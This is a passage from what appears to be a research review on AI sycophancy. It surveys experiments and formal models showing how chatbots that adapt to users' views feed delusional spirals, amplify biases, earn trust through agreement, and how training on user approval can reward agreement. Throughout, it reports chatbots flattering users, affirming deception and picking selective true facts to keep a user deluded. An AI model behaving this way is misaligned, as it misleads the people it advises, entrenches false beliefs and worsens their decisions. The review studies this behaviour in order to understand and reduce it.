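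Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In each round, the chatbot chooses between two facts. Each has a 40 percent chance of favoring the false claim, so at least one does 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²). A chatbot that always picks the fact the user wants to hear can therefore keep her deluded, even though most of the facts favor the true claim.

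Spirals also became much rarer at every rate of sycophancy when the user knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but had to infer how often it was sycophantic. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 percent of replies were sycophantic. Above 50 percent, the flattery was so obvious that the user stopped learning from the replies, and her belief stayed near 50 percent.

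A chatbot restricted to true facts was more dangerous to this informed user than one that made up facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truths leave fewer signs of sycophancy for her to notice.

How much this says about real people depends on the assumptions, especially the user's starting belief. She begins undecided, which is odd for the outlandish beliefs that motivated the research. If she were 88 percent sure of the truth at the start, the 31 percent risk would fall to about 0.4 percent. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers all the rates, and they base their argument on the comparison between chatbots. That comparison seems sound, but the absolute rates are not forecasts.

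The user also has no friends, newspapers or doctors to consult, and she treats the hundredth reply as if it were as informative as the first. A real person might notice that the chatbot had run out of new things to say, and would then count 12 replies as less than 12 pieces of evidence. But real people also forget where they heard things and don't apply Bayes' rule perfectly, so they could do worse than she does.

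*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds outside information to a related model. The model multiplies the strength of the chatbot's echo by the user's liking for flattery. If the product is above a threshold, a slight leaning grows into a fixed belief; otherwise the user naturally returns to a balanced view. Strong, genuine evidence from elsewhere can still reverse the fixed belief. The product is zero for a user who is indifferent to flattery, so she is safe in this model however much the chatbot echoes her. The threshold is a mathematical result, and nobody has measured it in people.

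### Loops in real conversations

Researchers cannot ethically try to give people delusions, so evidence about real delusional spirals comes from people who have already been through one. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses chat logs from 19 such users, containing 390,447 messages. An AI classifier marked 15 percent of the users' messages and 29 percent of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

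The researchers then tested whether one side's delusional messages helped predict the other's. A model in which influence ran both ways fit the logs much better than one in which the chatbot only reflected the user. A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted nearly twice as long.

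Over whole conversations, the biggest influence was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which on average roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion again. This resembles the adviser that overwrites its private estimate. Once the chatbot has agreed with the user, it rereads that agreement before every later answer, and nothing in the conversation brings it back to what it would have said at the start. The overwriting model is therefore probably the more realistic of the two for long chats.

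These 19 people had severe episodes and mostly came from a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots, so the numbers don't describe ordinary users. Prediction also doesn't prove cause, because something outside the chat, such as a sleepless week, could push a user's messages in the same direction for days. An earlier paper, *Technological folie à deux* (2025), found two-way influence across 300 conversations between GPT-4o-mini and simulated users. These simulations show how the model reacts to expressions of paranoia, but not how real people react to the model.

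### Bias that passes through training data

A loop can also form when an AI never adapts to the person it advises. The best-known experiments are in Glickman and Sharot's (2024) *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. First, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

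The researchers trained an image-recognition system on these answers, and 65 percent of its outputs were "more sad." New participants, who had no overall bias beforehand, then judged faces, saw the system's answer, and could change their own. By the last block of trials, 61 percent of their first answers, given before they saw the system's, were "more sad."

The system exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When the faces give little help in predicting an answer, a system can improve its predictions by choosing the more common one. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with artificial labels. The system reproduced the tilt when they trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point tilt toward "sad", but it classified every group as sad when they trained it on random labels with the same tilt.

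The bias did not increase when the judgments were passed through people instead of the system. The difference came partly from the answers themselves and partly from who participants thought had given them, since participants picked up less bias from the same system when they thought it was another person.

In the terms of the jar example, this adviser has s = 0 during the conversation, because it adapted in training, to other people's judgments. The experiment shows that people learn an adviser's bias and that an AI can enlarge a bias it gets from people, but it doesn't test an adviser that responds to each user. It also covered only one pass from people to AI and back, so the snowball effect described in the paper is an extrapolation, and a bias could level off after a few passes.

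Later work has looked for ways to interrupt the process. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified images of tissue with help from a biased AI and then without it. Warning them about the AI's errors and biases reduced the bias they acquired, but people who had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked alone throughout. In an earlier study by the same researchers, participants kept making the AI's mistakes after it stopped helping them.

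Groups of people and AI systems may behave differently from pairs. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites experiments with such mixed networks that found preliminary signs of less polarization.

### What judges learn for the next question

People can learn good habits from an adviser as well as bad ones. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error of their own first estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points.

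Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, found that this sort of learning can matter more than the use of advice on any single question. Students estimated ten distances between European capitals without advice, then twenty more, for which some got advice from an earlier participant each time and others got none. The researchers were interested in the initial estimate, J, on each new question.

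The initial estimates of students with advice improved, with their average error falling from about 60–66 percent to 46–49 percent. Students without advice did not improve. By the end, the final estimates of students with advice were 28 percentage points more accurate than those of students without it. Only 5 of those points came from moving toward the advice on the question at hand, and the other 23 came from better initial estimates. Across the three experiments, learning accounted for 76 to 94 percent of the benefit of reasonably good advice.

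The weight of advice does not measure any of this. A judge who ignores the advice about the distance between London and Rome has a weight of zero, but she may have noticed that her estimates are always too long and shorten her guess for Paris and Madrid.

Very bad advice did not significantly harm anyone's later estimates, even when nobody told the students how bad it was. People did learn a bias from advice about sad faces, probably because that advice was more plausible. The worst adviser's distances were off by 146 percent on average, and some must have looked absurd, whereas an answer of "more sad" never does.

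Schultze and colleagues think that judges learn by noticing a regular difference between their own estimates and the advice. If so, an adaptive adviser would hide that difference. Suppose a judge overestimates the number of coins in each jar by 10 on average, and her adviser's own estimates are unbiased. For each new jar, she corrects her guesses by a fifth of the average gap she has just seen. After ten jars with an adviser that doesn't adapt, her bias falls to 1.1 coins. If the adviser moves halfway toward her estimate, she sees only half the gap, and 3.5 coins of bias remain. If it repeats her estimate, she sees no gap, and her bias stays at 10 coins.

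No experiment has yet tested this with an adviser that adapts. The loss could be larger than calculated, because a judge may take a small gap as confirmation that her guesses are fine and so not correct them.

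## Do people trust and choose advisers that agree with them?

A judge who asks an adviser many questions forms an opinion of the adviser, and that opinion affects how much weight she gives later advice. If she finds out the right answers, she can count how often the adviser was right, but otherwise she has little to judge the adviser by except how often they agree.

An adaptive adviser can therefore start a second feedback loop. As it adapts, it agrees with the person more often, so the person trusts it more and gives its later advice more weight. If developers also train AI systems on users' approval, the next version may adapt even more.

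### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Agreement can be a sensible thing to go by. Suppose a judge answers questions with two options and is right 70 percent of the time, while an independent adviser is right with probability b. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on

0.7b + 0.3(1 − b) = 0.3 + 0.4b

of the questions. An adviser who is right 80 percent of the time agrees with her on 62 percent of them, and one who is right 60 percent of the time agrees on 54 percent. Over enough questions, she can tell which adviser is better without learning a single answer.

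This works only because she is usually right herself. If she were right half the time, good and bad advisers would agree with her equally often. If she were usually wrong, the better adviser would agree with her less.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people improve on this method by using their own confidence. If a judge is almost certain of her answer, an adviser who disagrees is probably wrong, but if she was guessing, she learns little about the adviser from the disagreement.

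In their experiments, participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second, said which held more, and stated their confidence. They then heard a virtual adviser's opinion and could revise their answer. Half of the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70 percent of the time.

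When the advisers were independent, people moved further toward the accurate ones whether or not they got feedback. The 23 participants without feedback also tended to rate the accurate advisers as more trustworthy, but that difference could be due to chance.

The second experiment, with 46 new participants, made the advice depend on the participant's answer. Two of the four advisers each agreed with the participant 79 percent of the time when the participant was right. When the participant was wrong, the first agreed 17 percent of the time and the second 83 percent. The first adviser was therefore right on 80 percent of questions but agreed on only 60 percent, while the second was right on 60 percent and agreed on 80 percent. Agreement from the second adviser slightly lowered the chance that the participant was right, from 70 to 69 percent.

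Participants who got no feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more, and accuracy had no detectable effect on those ratings. Accuracy did affect how far they moved toward the advice, but less than agreement did. Pescetelli and Yeung think confidence explains this, because people tend to be surer when they are right. Even participants who got feedback placed some extra trust in advisers who agreed with them more.

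A third experiment used advisers who were equally accurate and agreed equally often overall. Without feedback, people gave the highest ratings to the adviser who agreed mostly when they were confident. With feedback, they gave that adviser the lowest ratings and preferred one who agreed mostly when they were unsure, which is when support is most useful.

### How copying defeats the method

If the adviser who is right 60 percent of the time repeats the judge's answer on half of the questions, it will agree with her on 77 percent of all questions. The honest adviser who is right 80 percent of the time agrees with her on only 62 percent, and an adviser who is never wrong agrees on 70 percent. Copying about one answer in six would be enough to match the honest adviser's 62 percent.

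Using her confidence doesn't solve the problem. When she is 90 percent sure of her answers, and 90 percent of them are right, the copying adviser agrees with her 79 percent of the time and the honest one 74 percent, so she will trust the copying adviser more. If she later asks both a question without giving her own answer, the copying adviser will be right 60 percent of the time and the honest one 80 percent.

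She could detect the copying by comparing how often each adviser agrees with her when she is only guessing. The honest adviser agrees half the time, while the copying one still agrees 75 percent of the time. But few users are likely to keep such careful records.

Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated groups of people who chose their advisers by how much they trusted them. When feedback was rare, people came to trust those who shared their bias, and the biases could become more extreme. Shared bias was enough to make agreement misleading, even though none of the simulated people was trying to flatter anyone.

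### Assistants that are always wrong

An agreeable adviser does more harm when people don't notice its mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people often miss a chatbot's mistakes. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about science and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a helpful version always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful version always argued for the wrong one.

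In the largest of these experiments on chatbots alone, 203 students had such conversations. For the fifth question, the researchers picked the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the chatbot argued against that answer. Among students who had learned the right answer after each conversation, 67 percent gave in to the helpful chatbot and 21 percent to the unhelpful one. Among students who had not, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the fifth question was one that participants felt unsure about, and about nine in ten switched to the chatbot's answer, whether the chatbot had been right or wrong until then.

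This seems to contradict Pescetelli and Yeung, whose participants could recognize good advisers without feedback. Jones and colleagues suggest that their choice of questions may be one explanation. They chose the first four so that each participant had answered two correctly and two incorrectly, and the chatbot agreed with the participant on two of the four. In the formula above, this corresponds to a judge who is right half the time, so participants could not use agreement to tell which chatbot they had. Another possibility is that a chatbot can explain away an implausible answer, which a recorded voice saying "left" or "right" cannot do.

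In the earlier experiment without feedback, some participants estimated that the unhelpful chatbot had been wrong more often than the helpful one, but they followed both equally.

People also trusted the chatbots from the start. In a fourth experiment, where everyone got feedback, participants sided with the adviser in 83 percent of first disagreements when it was a chatbot and 50 percent when it was a human. A perfect record raised the chatbots' rate only a little, while a mixed record lowered it. If people start with high trust and lose it when they discover mistakes, an adviser that makes the same mistakes they do is well placed to keep that trust, because agreement gives them no reason to check.

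These chatbots argued for the answers researchers had assigned them, so the experiments did not test adaptation itself. They show how much people depend on learning the right answers, but users often cannot learn them when they ask about a career, a relationship or a medical symptom.

### Giving weight to partners who listen

People may also reward an adviser for listening to them, even if they don't think it is more accurate. In *Reciprocity of social influence*, Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring (2018) had students mark where a dot had appeared on a screen, then showed them a partner's mark. On some trials the student then revised their own mark, and on others they watched the partner revise. The students believed their partners were people in other rooms, but a computer produced all the partners' marks.

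In a study by Mahmoodi and colleagues, students shifted their answers further toward a partner who had shifted toward them than toward one who had mostly ignored them. They liked the first partner more (7.6 out of 10, compared with 5.9) but did not rate that partner as more accurate. The researchers conclude that people return influence as they would return a favor.

The effect was small. In a second experiment, a single partner moved halfway toward the student's mark in one part and 7 percent of the way in the other. Students gave the partner's mark between 0.05 and 0.08 more weight in the part where the partner moved halfway, depending on which part came first.

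More trust could in principle make up for adaptation, but offsetting an adaptation rate of 0.5 would require doubling the weight a person gives to advice. For the average student, that means going from 0.34 to 0.68, and an increase of 0.08 only brings the weight to 0.42.

It is also unclear whether people reciprocate with machines. When Mahmoodi and colleagues told another 30 students that their partner was a computer, the effect disappeared. If anything, these students gave more weight to the computer when it ignored them. They also gave it more weight overall than the other students gave their supposed human partner (0.42 compared with 0.34). However, this computer only moved a dot, and people might respond to a chatbot that says "you've convinced me" more as they would to a person.

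### Agreeable AI is popular

People seem to trust AI more when it takes their side. The best-known evidence is from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026). The study first found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. In another set of prompts, about actions that included deception and self-harm, the models endorsed the action 47 percent of the time. This second figure counts only replies that took a clear side, which were about a fifth of a typical model's replies, so the share of all replies that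 endorsed the action was much lower.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. The preprint describes two of them in detail. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the main character to be wrong. They then read an AI reply that either supported the character or agreed with the Reddit users, and answered questions as if they were the character. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. All ratings were on seven-point scales.

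| Effect of the sycophantic AI, compared with the other AI | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points | −0.49 points |
| Rated quality of the replies | about 9% higher | about 9% higher |

In both experiments, participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The effects held across personality traits, demographic groups and attitudes to AI.

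The effects on people's conviction that they were right are harder to interpret than the popularity of advisers that agree. Some people who discussed their own conflicts may have been right, and no one checked whether they were. In the imagined conflicts, the comparison reply criticized the character, so part of the two-point gap may come from criticism lowering people's conviction rather than support raising it.

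Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, addressed this by adding a neutral AI that presented several perspectives without taking sides. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal topics over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. People who used the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but not detectably more certain than people who used the neutral one. This suggests that criticism accounted for some of the gap Cheng and colleagues found.

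The sycophantic AI was still more popular than the neutral one. People felt better understood by it, found it more helpful and had stronger intentions to act on its advice. This suggests that agreement raises w, the weight people give advice, although the study measured only their intentions. People also felt more understood as the three weeks went on, even though the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations.

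In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with all three kinds of AI, unlabeled, and then choose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

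Nearly half of the participants therefore chose an AI that did not simply take their side, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that users did not want more sycophancy. People may also differ in the kind of agreement they want. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people read replies from three AI advisers to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. One adviser appealed to a value the participant held, such as care for family, but recommended the option that value seemed to count against. For instance, it might recommend the promotion because the extra money would support the children. Participants chose that adviser 40 percent of the time, more often than either of the two that recommended the expected option.

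The researchers inferred the expected option from a questionnaire about values, so it did not always match what the participant wanted to do. Even so, the result suggests that an adviser can be popular without giving up its conclusion, if it argues from the user's values. When participants imagined the advisers doing tasks for them, their preference shifted toward the adviser that agreed with both their values and the expected option.

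### Agreement that goes unnoticed

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AIs as equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. If they had recognized the sycophancy, they could have trusted it less. They may have missed it because the models rarely said outright that the user was right. When a user asked about having deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, the reply called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

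Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either kept its position or moved toward the user's, and that was either complimentary or neutral in tone. People found the complimentary chatbot less authentic and trusted it less when it changed its position, but they found the neutral chatbot more authentic and trusted it more when it did so.

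The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* explains that the changes of opinion were much less noticeable without the compliments. A developer who responded to complaints about sycophancy by removing only the praise could therefore make adaptation harder to detect and more persuasive.

People in this experiment could see the chatbot state one opinion and then another. Adaptation should be even harder to detect when someone includes her own estimate in her first message, because she sees no change in the chatbot's opinion.

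Compliments don't always backfire, though. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, chatbots whose first message flattered the participant were more likely to win the disagreement. The researchers did not control who got flattered, so the flattery may not be why those chatbots won. The chatbots were also holding to their position, and a compliment may seem less suspicious when it comes from someone who disagrees.

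### Why subordinates become yes men

Economists studied the incentive to agree long before chatbots existed. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers can have an incentive to conform to their manager's opinion when the manager judges their work subjectively. This incentive comes from the manager's attempt to reward good work, and can exist even if she doesn't enjoy flattery.

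Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes a manager who wants to know some number and has a rough estimate of her own. An employee can get a better estimate by working harder. If no one will ever learn the true number, the manager can judge the employee's report only by how close it is to her own estimate.

This is a reasonable test as long as the employee doesn't know the manager's estimate. His best guess of her estimate is then his own honest one, and working harder tends to bring it closer to hers. But if he gets a hint of her view, he can earn more by shifting his answer toward it.

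A simple version in this report's notation shows how far. Let J be the manager's estimate, P the employee's and A his report. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, neither has other information about the number, and his reward falls with the squared distance between A and J. He also has a hint of J, with an error variance of h. His best report is his best guess of J, which combines P with the hint. The weight on the hint, which plays the role of the adaptation rate, is

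s = (var(P) + var(J)) / (var(P) + var(J) + h)

Suppose his errors have a standard deviation of 5 coins and hers 10, as with the better adviser earlier. If the hint is typically off by 5 coins, then s = 125/150, or 0.83. When he privately thinks the jar holds 60 coins and the hint is 100, he reports about 93. If he were aiming for accuracy, he would never use a rate above 0.2. If he knows her estimate exactly, h is 0 and s is 1, so he repeats her number and gains nothing from counting carefully.

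Rewarding the employee for matching the manager's estimate encourages him to work, but also to agree with her. Prendergast showed that a firm may do best to give up such incentive pay so that workers stay honest, even though they then put in less effort.

### Training on users' approval

Prendergast's argument applies to AI to the extent that people rate answers by comparing them with what they already believe. Training on ratings favors whatever raises them, whether or not the model wants a reward. A user who includes her estimate in the question also states her belief directly, so the model doesn't have to infer it from hints.

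The judge in the earlier example is right 70 percent of the time. If she approves of every answer that matches her own, an honest model that is right 80 percent of the time gets her approval on 62 percent of questions. A model that always repeats her answer gets her approval on every question but is right on only 70 percent. Training on her approval would therefore favor the less accurate model. If she learned the correct answers before rating, the honest model would get her approval on 80 percent of questions and the other model on 70 percent.

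Cheng and colleagues argue that real ratings could have this effect, since their participants rated sycophantic replies more highly. They also point out that developers have little commercial reason to curb sycophancy if it keeps users coming back. But they did not train a model on their participants' preferences, so they did not test the last step of the loop.

Several things make the incentive weaker for AI than for the employee. People also rate answers for clarity, detail and usefulness, so a model that only repeated the user would not do well. Hired raters may have no opinion on a question, or may look up the answer. Developers can also train models on problems with known solutions, or train them specifically to agree less with users, as Atwell and colleagues did with a small model. In the experiment with bets, Claude and Mistral leaned against the user, so commercial training doesn't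 always produce a model that takes the user's side.

AI advisers should therefore face the most pressure to agree when users state their own view first, rate the advice and never find out who was right. Personal advice often meets all three conditions.

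## Does advice that leans toward the user make real decisions worse?

An AI that leans toward its users could leave them worse off than if they had decided alone. It could also help them, but less than an independent adviser would. Detecting the first problem requires a comparison group without AI, and detecting the second requires a group with a less sycophantic adviser, but few experiments have included both.

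The broadest evidence on actual decisions compares AI with no AI. In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each from a set of 30. The tasks included splitting $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, and deciding how much of $3 to give a stranger. Most involved real money.

After reading about a task, participants said which of two options they were leaning toward, such as giving little or giving a lot. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide right away, talk to an ordinary chatbot first, or talk first to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The researchers drafted an opening message that mentioned the participant's leaning, and about 86 percent of participants sent it unchanged. A typical conversation lasted three minutes.

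The ordinary chatbot favored the user's side. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't, and 62 percent of the arguments it raised supported that leaning.

People who leaned in opposite directions ended closer together after getting this advice, although taking it at face value should have moved them further apart. Without AI, their final decisions differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average, and talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. Only one task, in which people said how much they would pay for coffee, showed marginal evidence of a wider gap.

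Part of the effect came from three tasks with only two options, where random changes of mind alone can make the groups more alike. When Conlon and Schwardmann measured people's confidence in each option, rather than their choices, for those tasks, the overall reduction was about 0.14.

Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3 percent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap, and only 10.0 percent predicted a reduction as large as the one observed. They had just answered a survey question about how sycophantic the chatbot would be, which may have made them more pessimistic.

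The slant still mattered. The more sycophantic chatbot had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. This raised the share of arguments supporting the person's leaning to 77 percent, and the gap shrank by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change.

### Better than no advice, worse than independent advice

A smaller gap is a weak test of whether adaptation does harm. Suppose two judges start from different estimates, J₁ and J₂, and consult an adviser with the same private estimate. Subtracting one judge's final estimate from the other's gives

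F₁ − F₂ = [1 − w(1 − s)] (J₁ − J₂)

If both judges give the advice some weight, their estimates move closer together for any s below 1. The gap widens only if s is above 1, which means the adviser recommends something more extreme than the user's own estimate.

In the coin-jar example, judge and adviser are equally accurate and the weight of advice is 0.39. If two judges start 40 coins apart, the results are:

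| Advice | Typical error of each judge | Gap between the judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| Adapted halfway (s = 0.5) | 8.3 | 32.2 |
| Independent (s = 0) | 7.2 | 24.4 |

Adapted advice would help compared with no advice but hurt compared with independent advice, so researchers could correctly reach either conclusion depending on which comparison they made.

Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a chatbot that gave equal numbers of arguments for each side, but results from the two they tested allow a rough estimate of its effect. Raising the share of supporting arguments by 15 percentage points reduced convergence by 0.18 standard deviations. If that relationship stayed linear down to a share of 50 percent, which is outside the range they tested, a balanced chatbot would have narrowed the gap by about 0.36 standard deviations instead of 0.22. A balanced chatbot is also not quite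 the same as an independent one, because on some questions most of the good arguments are on one side.

A smaller gap isn't always an improvement either, because two people who care differently about strangers have good reason to give different amounts of money. Accuracy is a better test, and seven of the tasks had a correct answer. On those tasks, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot than without AI. With the more sycophantic chatbot, they were 0.10 or 0.04 standard deviations smaller, depending on the statistical model, and the difference between the two chatbots could be due to chance.

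### Do users see through the slant?

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the narrower gap with their model of users who correct for the tilt they expect. If d is +1 for a user who leans up and −1 for one who leans down, the AI chooses the advice A that maximizes

−(A − P)² + 2bdA

The first term penalizes it for departing from its private estimate, and the second rewards it for moving in the user's direction. The best compromise is A = P + bd, so b is the size of the tilt. If the user expects a tilt of e and gives the corrected advice a weight of k, her final estimate is

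F = J + k(A − ed − J)

If two users leaning in opposite directions start a distance G apart, the advice changes the gap between them by

k[2(b − e) − G]

The gap between users shrinks by kG when the AI's tilt (b) equals the tilt they expect (e). It shrinks by less when the tilt is larger than expected, as with the more sycophantic chatbot, and widens only if the tilt exceeds what users expected by more than half the original gap. For users who start at +10 and −10 and expect no tilt, the AI would have to tilt its advice by more than 10 to widen the gap.

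The model predicts that inexperienced users, who expect too little sycophancy, will converge less. The data support this prediction. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 among the 1,029 participants who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the other 481 (p = 0.02 for the difference).

The results for the more sycophantic chatbot fit the model less well. In the model, the advantage of experience depends on how much more tilt experienced users expect, not on how much tilt there is. Experienced users should therefore have had the same advantage with this chatbot, but the gap shrank by only 0.03 in both groups.

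Regular users may give AI advice more weight. They found the conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful than other participants did. Extra weight would strengthen the ordinary chatbot's effect but make little difference with the more sycophantic one, whose effect was close to zero. The estimates are too noisy to rule out either explanation, and a direct test would have to vary what users expect.

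There is better evidence that the chatbot helped by giving people information. The gap narrowed more in conversations where the AI stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments. On questions with a correct answer, it also narrowed more when the AI mentioned a number close to that answer. Longer conversations had no detectable advantage. Opposing arguments and facts had no detectably greater effect when the AI gave more supporting arguments, which counts against the idea that some sycophancy makes people more receptive. These are correlations, so other differences between the conversations could explain them.

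### Could other chatbots do more harm?

The result would matter less if the experiment had used an unusually balanced chatbot, so Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the experiment's other chatbot. Sycophancy showed no significant trend from 2024 onward. The comparison used only each model's first reply, so it doesn't show whether some models become more slanted as a conversation goes on.

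Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that difference was only marginally significant. These differences are tiny, but they go against the view that users always prefer more agreement.

People may like roughly the amount of agreement that today's chatbots provide. That would explain both this result and the popularity of the sycophantic AI that Ibrahim and colleagues tested against a neutral and a challenging one. People would then dislike both a balanced chatbot and an extremely agreeable one, and companies would have little commercial reason to make their chatbots more or less agreeable.

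Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people turn to AI mainly for decisions where it does the most harm. Participants were more likely to want AI for complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less likely to want it for moral ones. The gap narrowed about as much in tasks where participants had asked for AI as in the others.

### When the alternative is a more critical chatbot

Sycophancy looks much more harmful in experiments that compare two chatbots. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with basic knowledge of machine learning to fix two prediction programs, each with four planted errors, such as a dataset with ten times as many examples of one category as of the other. For each program, students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix it with a chatbot's help. Everyone used a highly sycophantic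 chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other.

With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 49 percent of the improvement that fixing all four errors would bring. With the highly sycophantic one, they achieved 5 percent, which is indistinguishable from no improvement.

Students included a mistaken idea in a similar share of their questions to each chatbot and relied on both about equally often, but the advice they got differed. For example, one student suggested a mistaken diagnosis to the highly sycophantic chatbot, got irrelevant code based on it, and spent several rounds trying to make the code run.

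Bo and colleagues also had students rate 12 statements about each program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), before and after using the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot moved students' ratings toward the correct answers, although it did not detectably change how many statements they got right. The highly sycophantic chatbot lowered confidence-weighted scores relative to the less sycophantic one, by about 22 points among lighter users of AI but only about 4 among heavier users. This fits the prediction that sycophancy harms inexperienced users more, but only nine of the 24 students used chatbots less than daily.

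The students were mostly unaware of the sycophancy. Seventeen described no difference between the two chatbots related to it, and on average the students rated both as similarly helpful and reliable. Some blamed the worse advice on how they had worded their questions. If people can't tell two such different chatbots apart, they can at best apply the same correction to both, so an unusually sycophantic one will still mislead them.

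The 5 percent is the students' improvement over the faulty program they started with. Bo and colleagues had no group without AI, so it's unclear whether students working alone would have improved the program more, improved it just as little, or made it worse.

The less sycophantic chatbot was also better informed than an ordinary chatbot, because another model had read the solutions, identified the student's likely misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots in the study. The researchers acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the difference between the two. Their result is best read as the harm from replacing a well-informed tutor with one that endorses mistakes.

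Political attitudes show a similar pattern. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. They concluded that sycophantic chatbots can make people's attitudes more extreme and increase their overconfidence (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the chatbots also led people to see themselves more favorably relative to the average person.

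However, Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard models in those experiments had no effect on political attitudes. Only chatbots made explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable affected them, and only sometimes. The results therefore show that a chatbot can push people toward more extreme views, but not that ordinary chatbots do.

The same question about comparison groups applies to other studies. Cheng and colleagues found that people were less willing to repair a relationship after talking to a sycophantic AI than after talking to one that was not sycophantic. In the number-rule experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, the default chatbot did badly compared with randomly chosen examples, a form of independent evidence.

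### Advice that left donations unchanged

The November 2026 paper *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* reports an experiment in which 423 decision-makers entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, others with another participant, and the rest decided alone.

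The average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, although the AI affirmed the plans of 87 percent of people and human advisers affirmed those of 47 percent. People also found the AI considerably more trustworthy and convincing.

This is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem. The figures imply a 95 percent interval of about −£10 to +£1 for the AI's effect, so the AI could have reduced donations substantially. Averages can also hide opposite changes, for instance if generous people gave more and others gave less.

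Nobody in this experiment received the AI's independent opinion. When asked directly, the model had given away the whole £97, but in conversation it suggested about £37 on average when it named a sum. Someone who planned to give £26 and gave the advice a weight of 0.39 would raise that to £30 after hearing £37, and to £54 after hearing £97. The £54 may be too high, because people may give less weight to advice so far from their own plan. There is no correct donation, so the larger one would not necessarily be better. But the example shows how adaptation could change a decision a great deal even if the advised group's donations did not differ from those of the group that got no advice.

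### Task, outcome and dose

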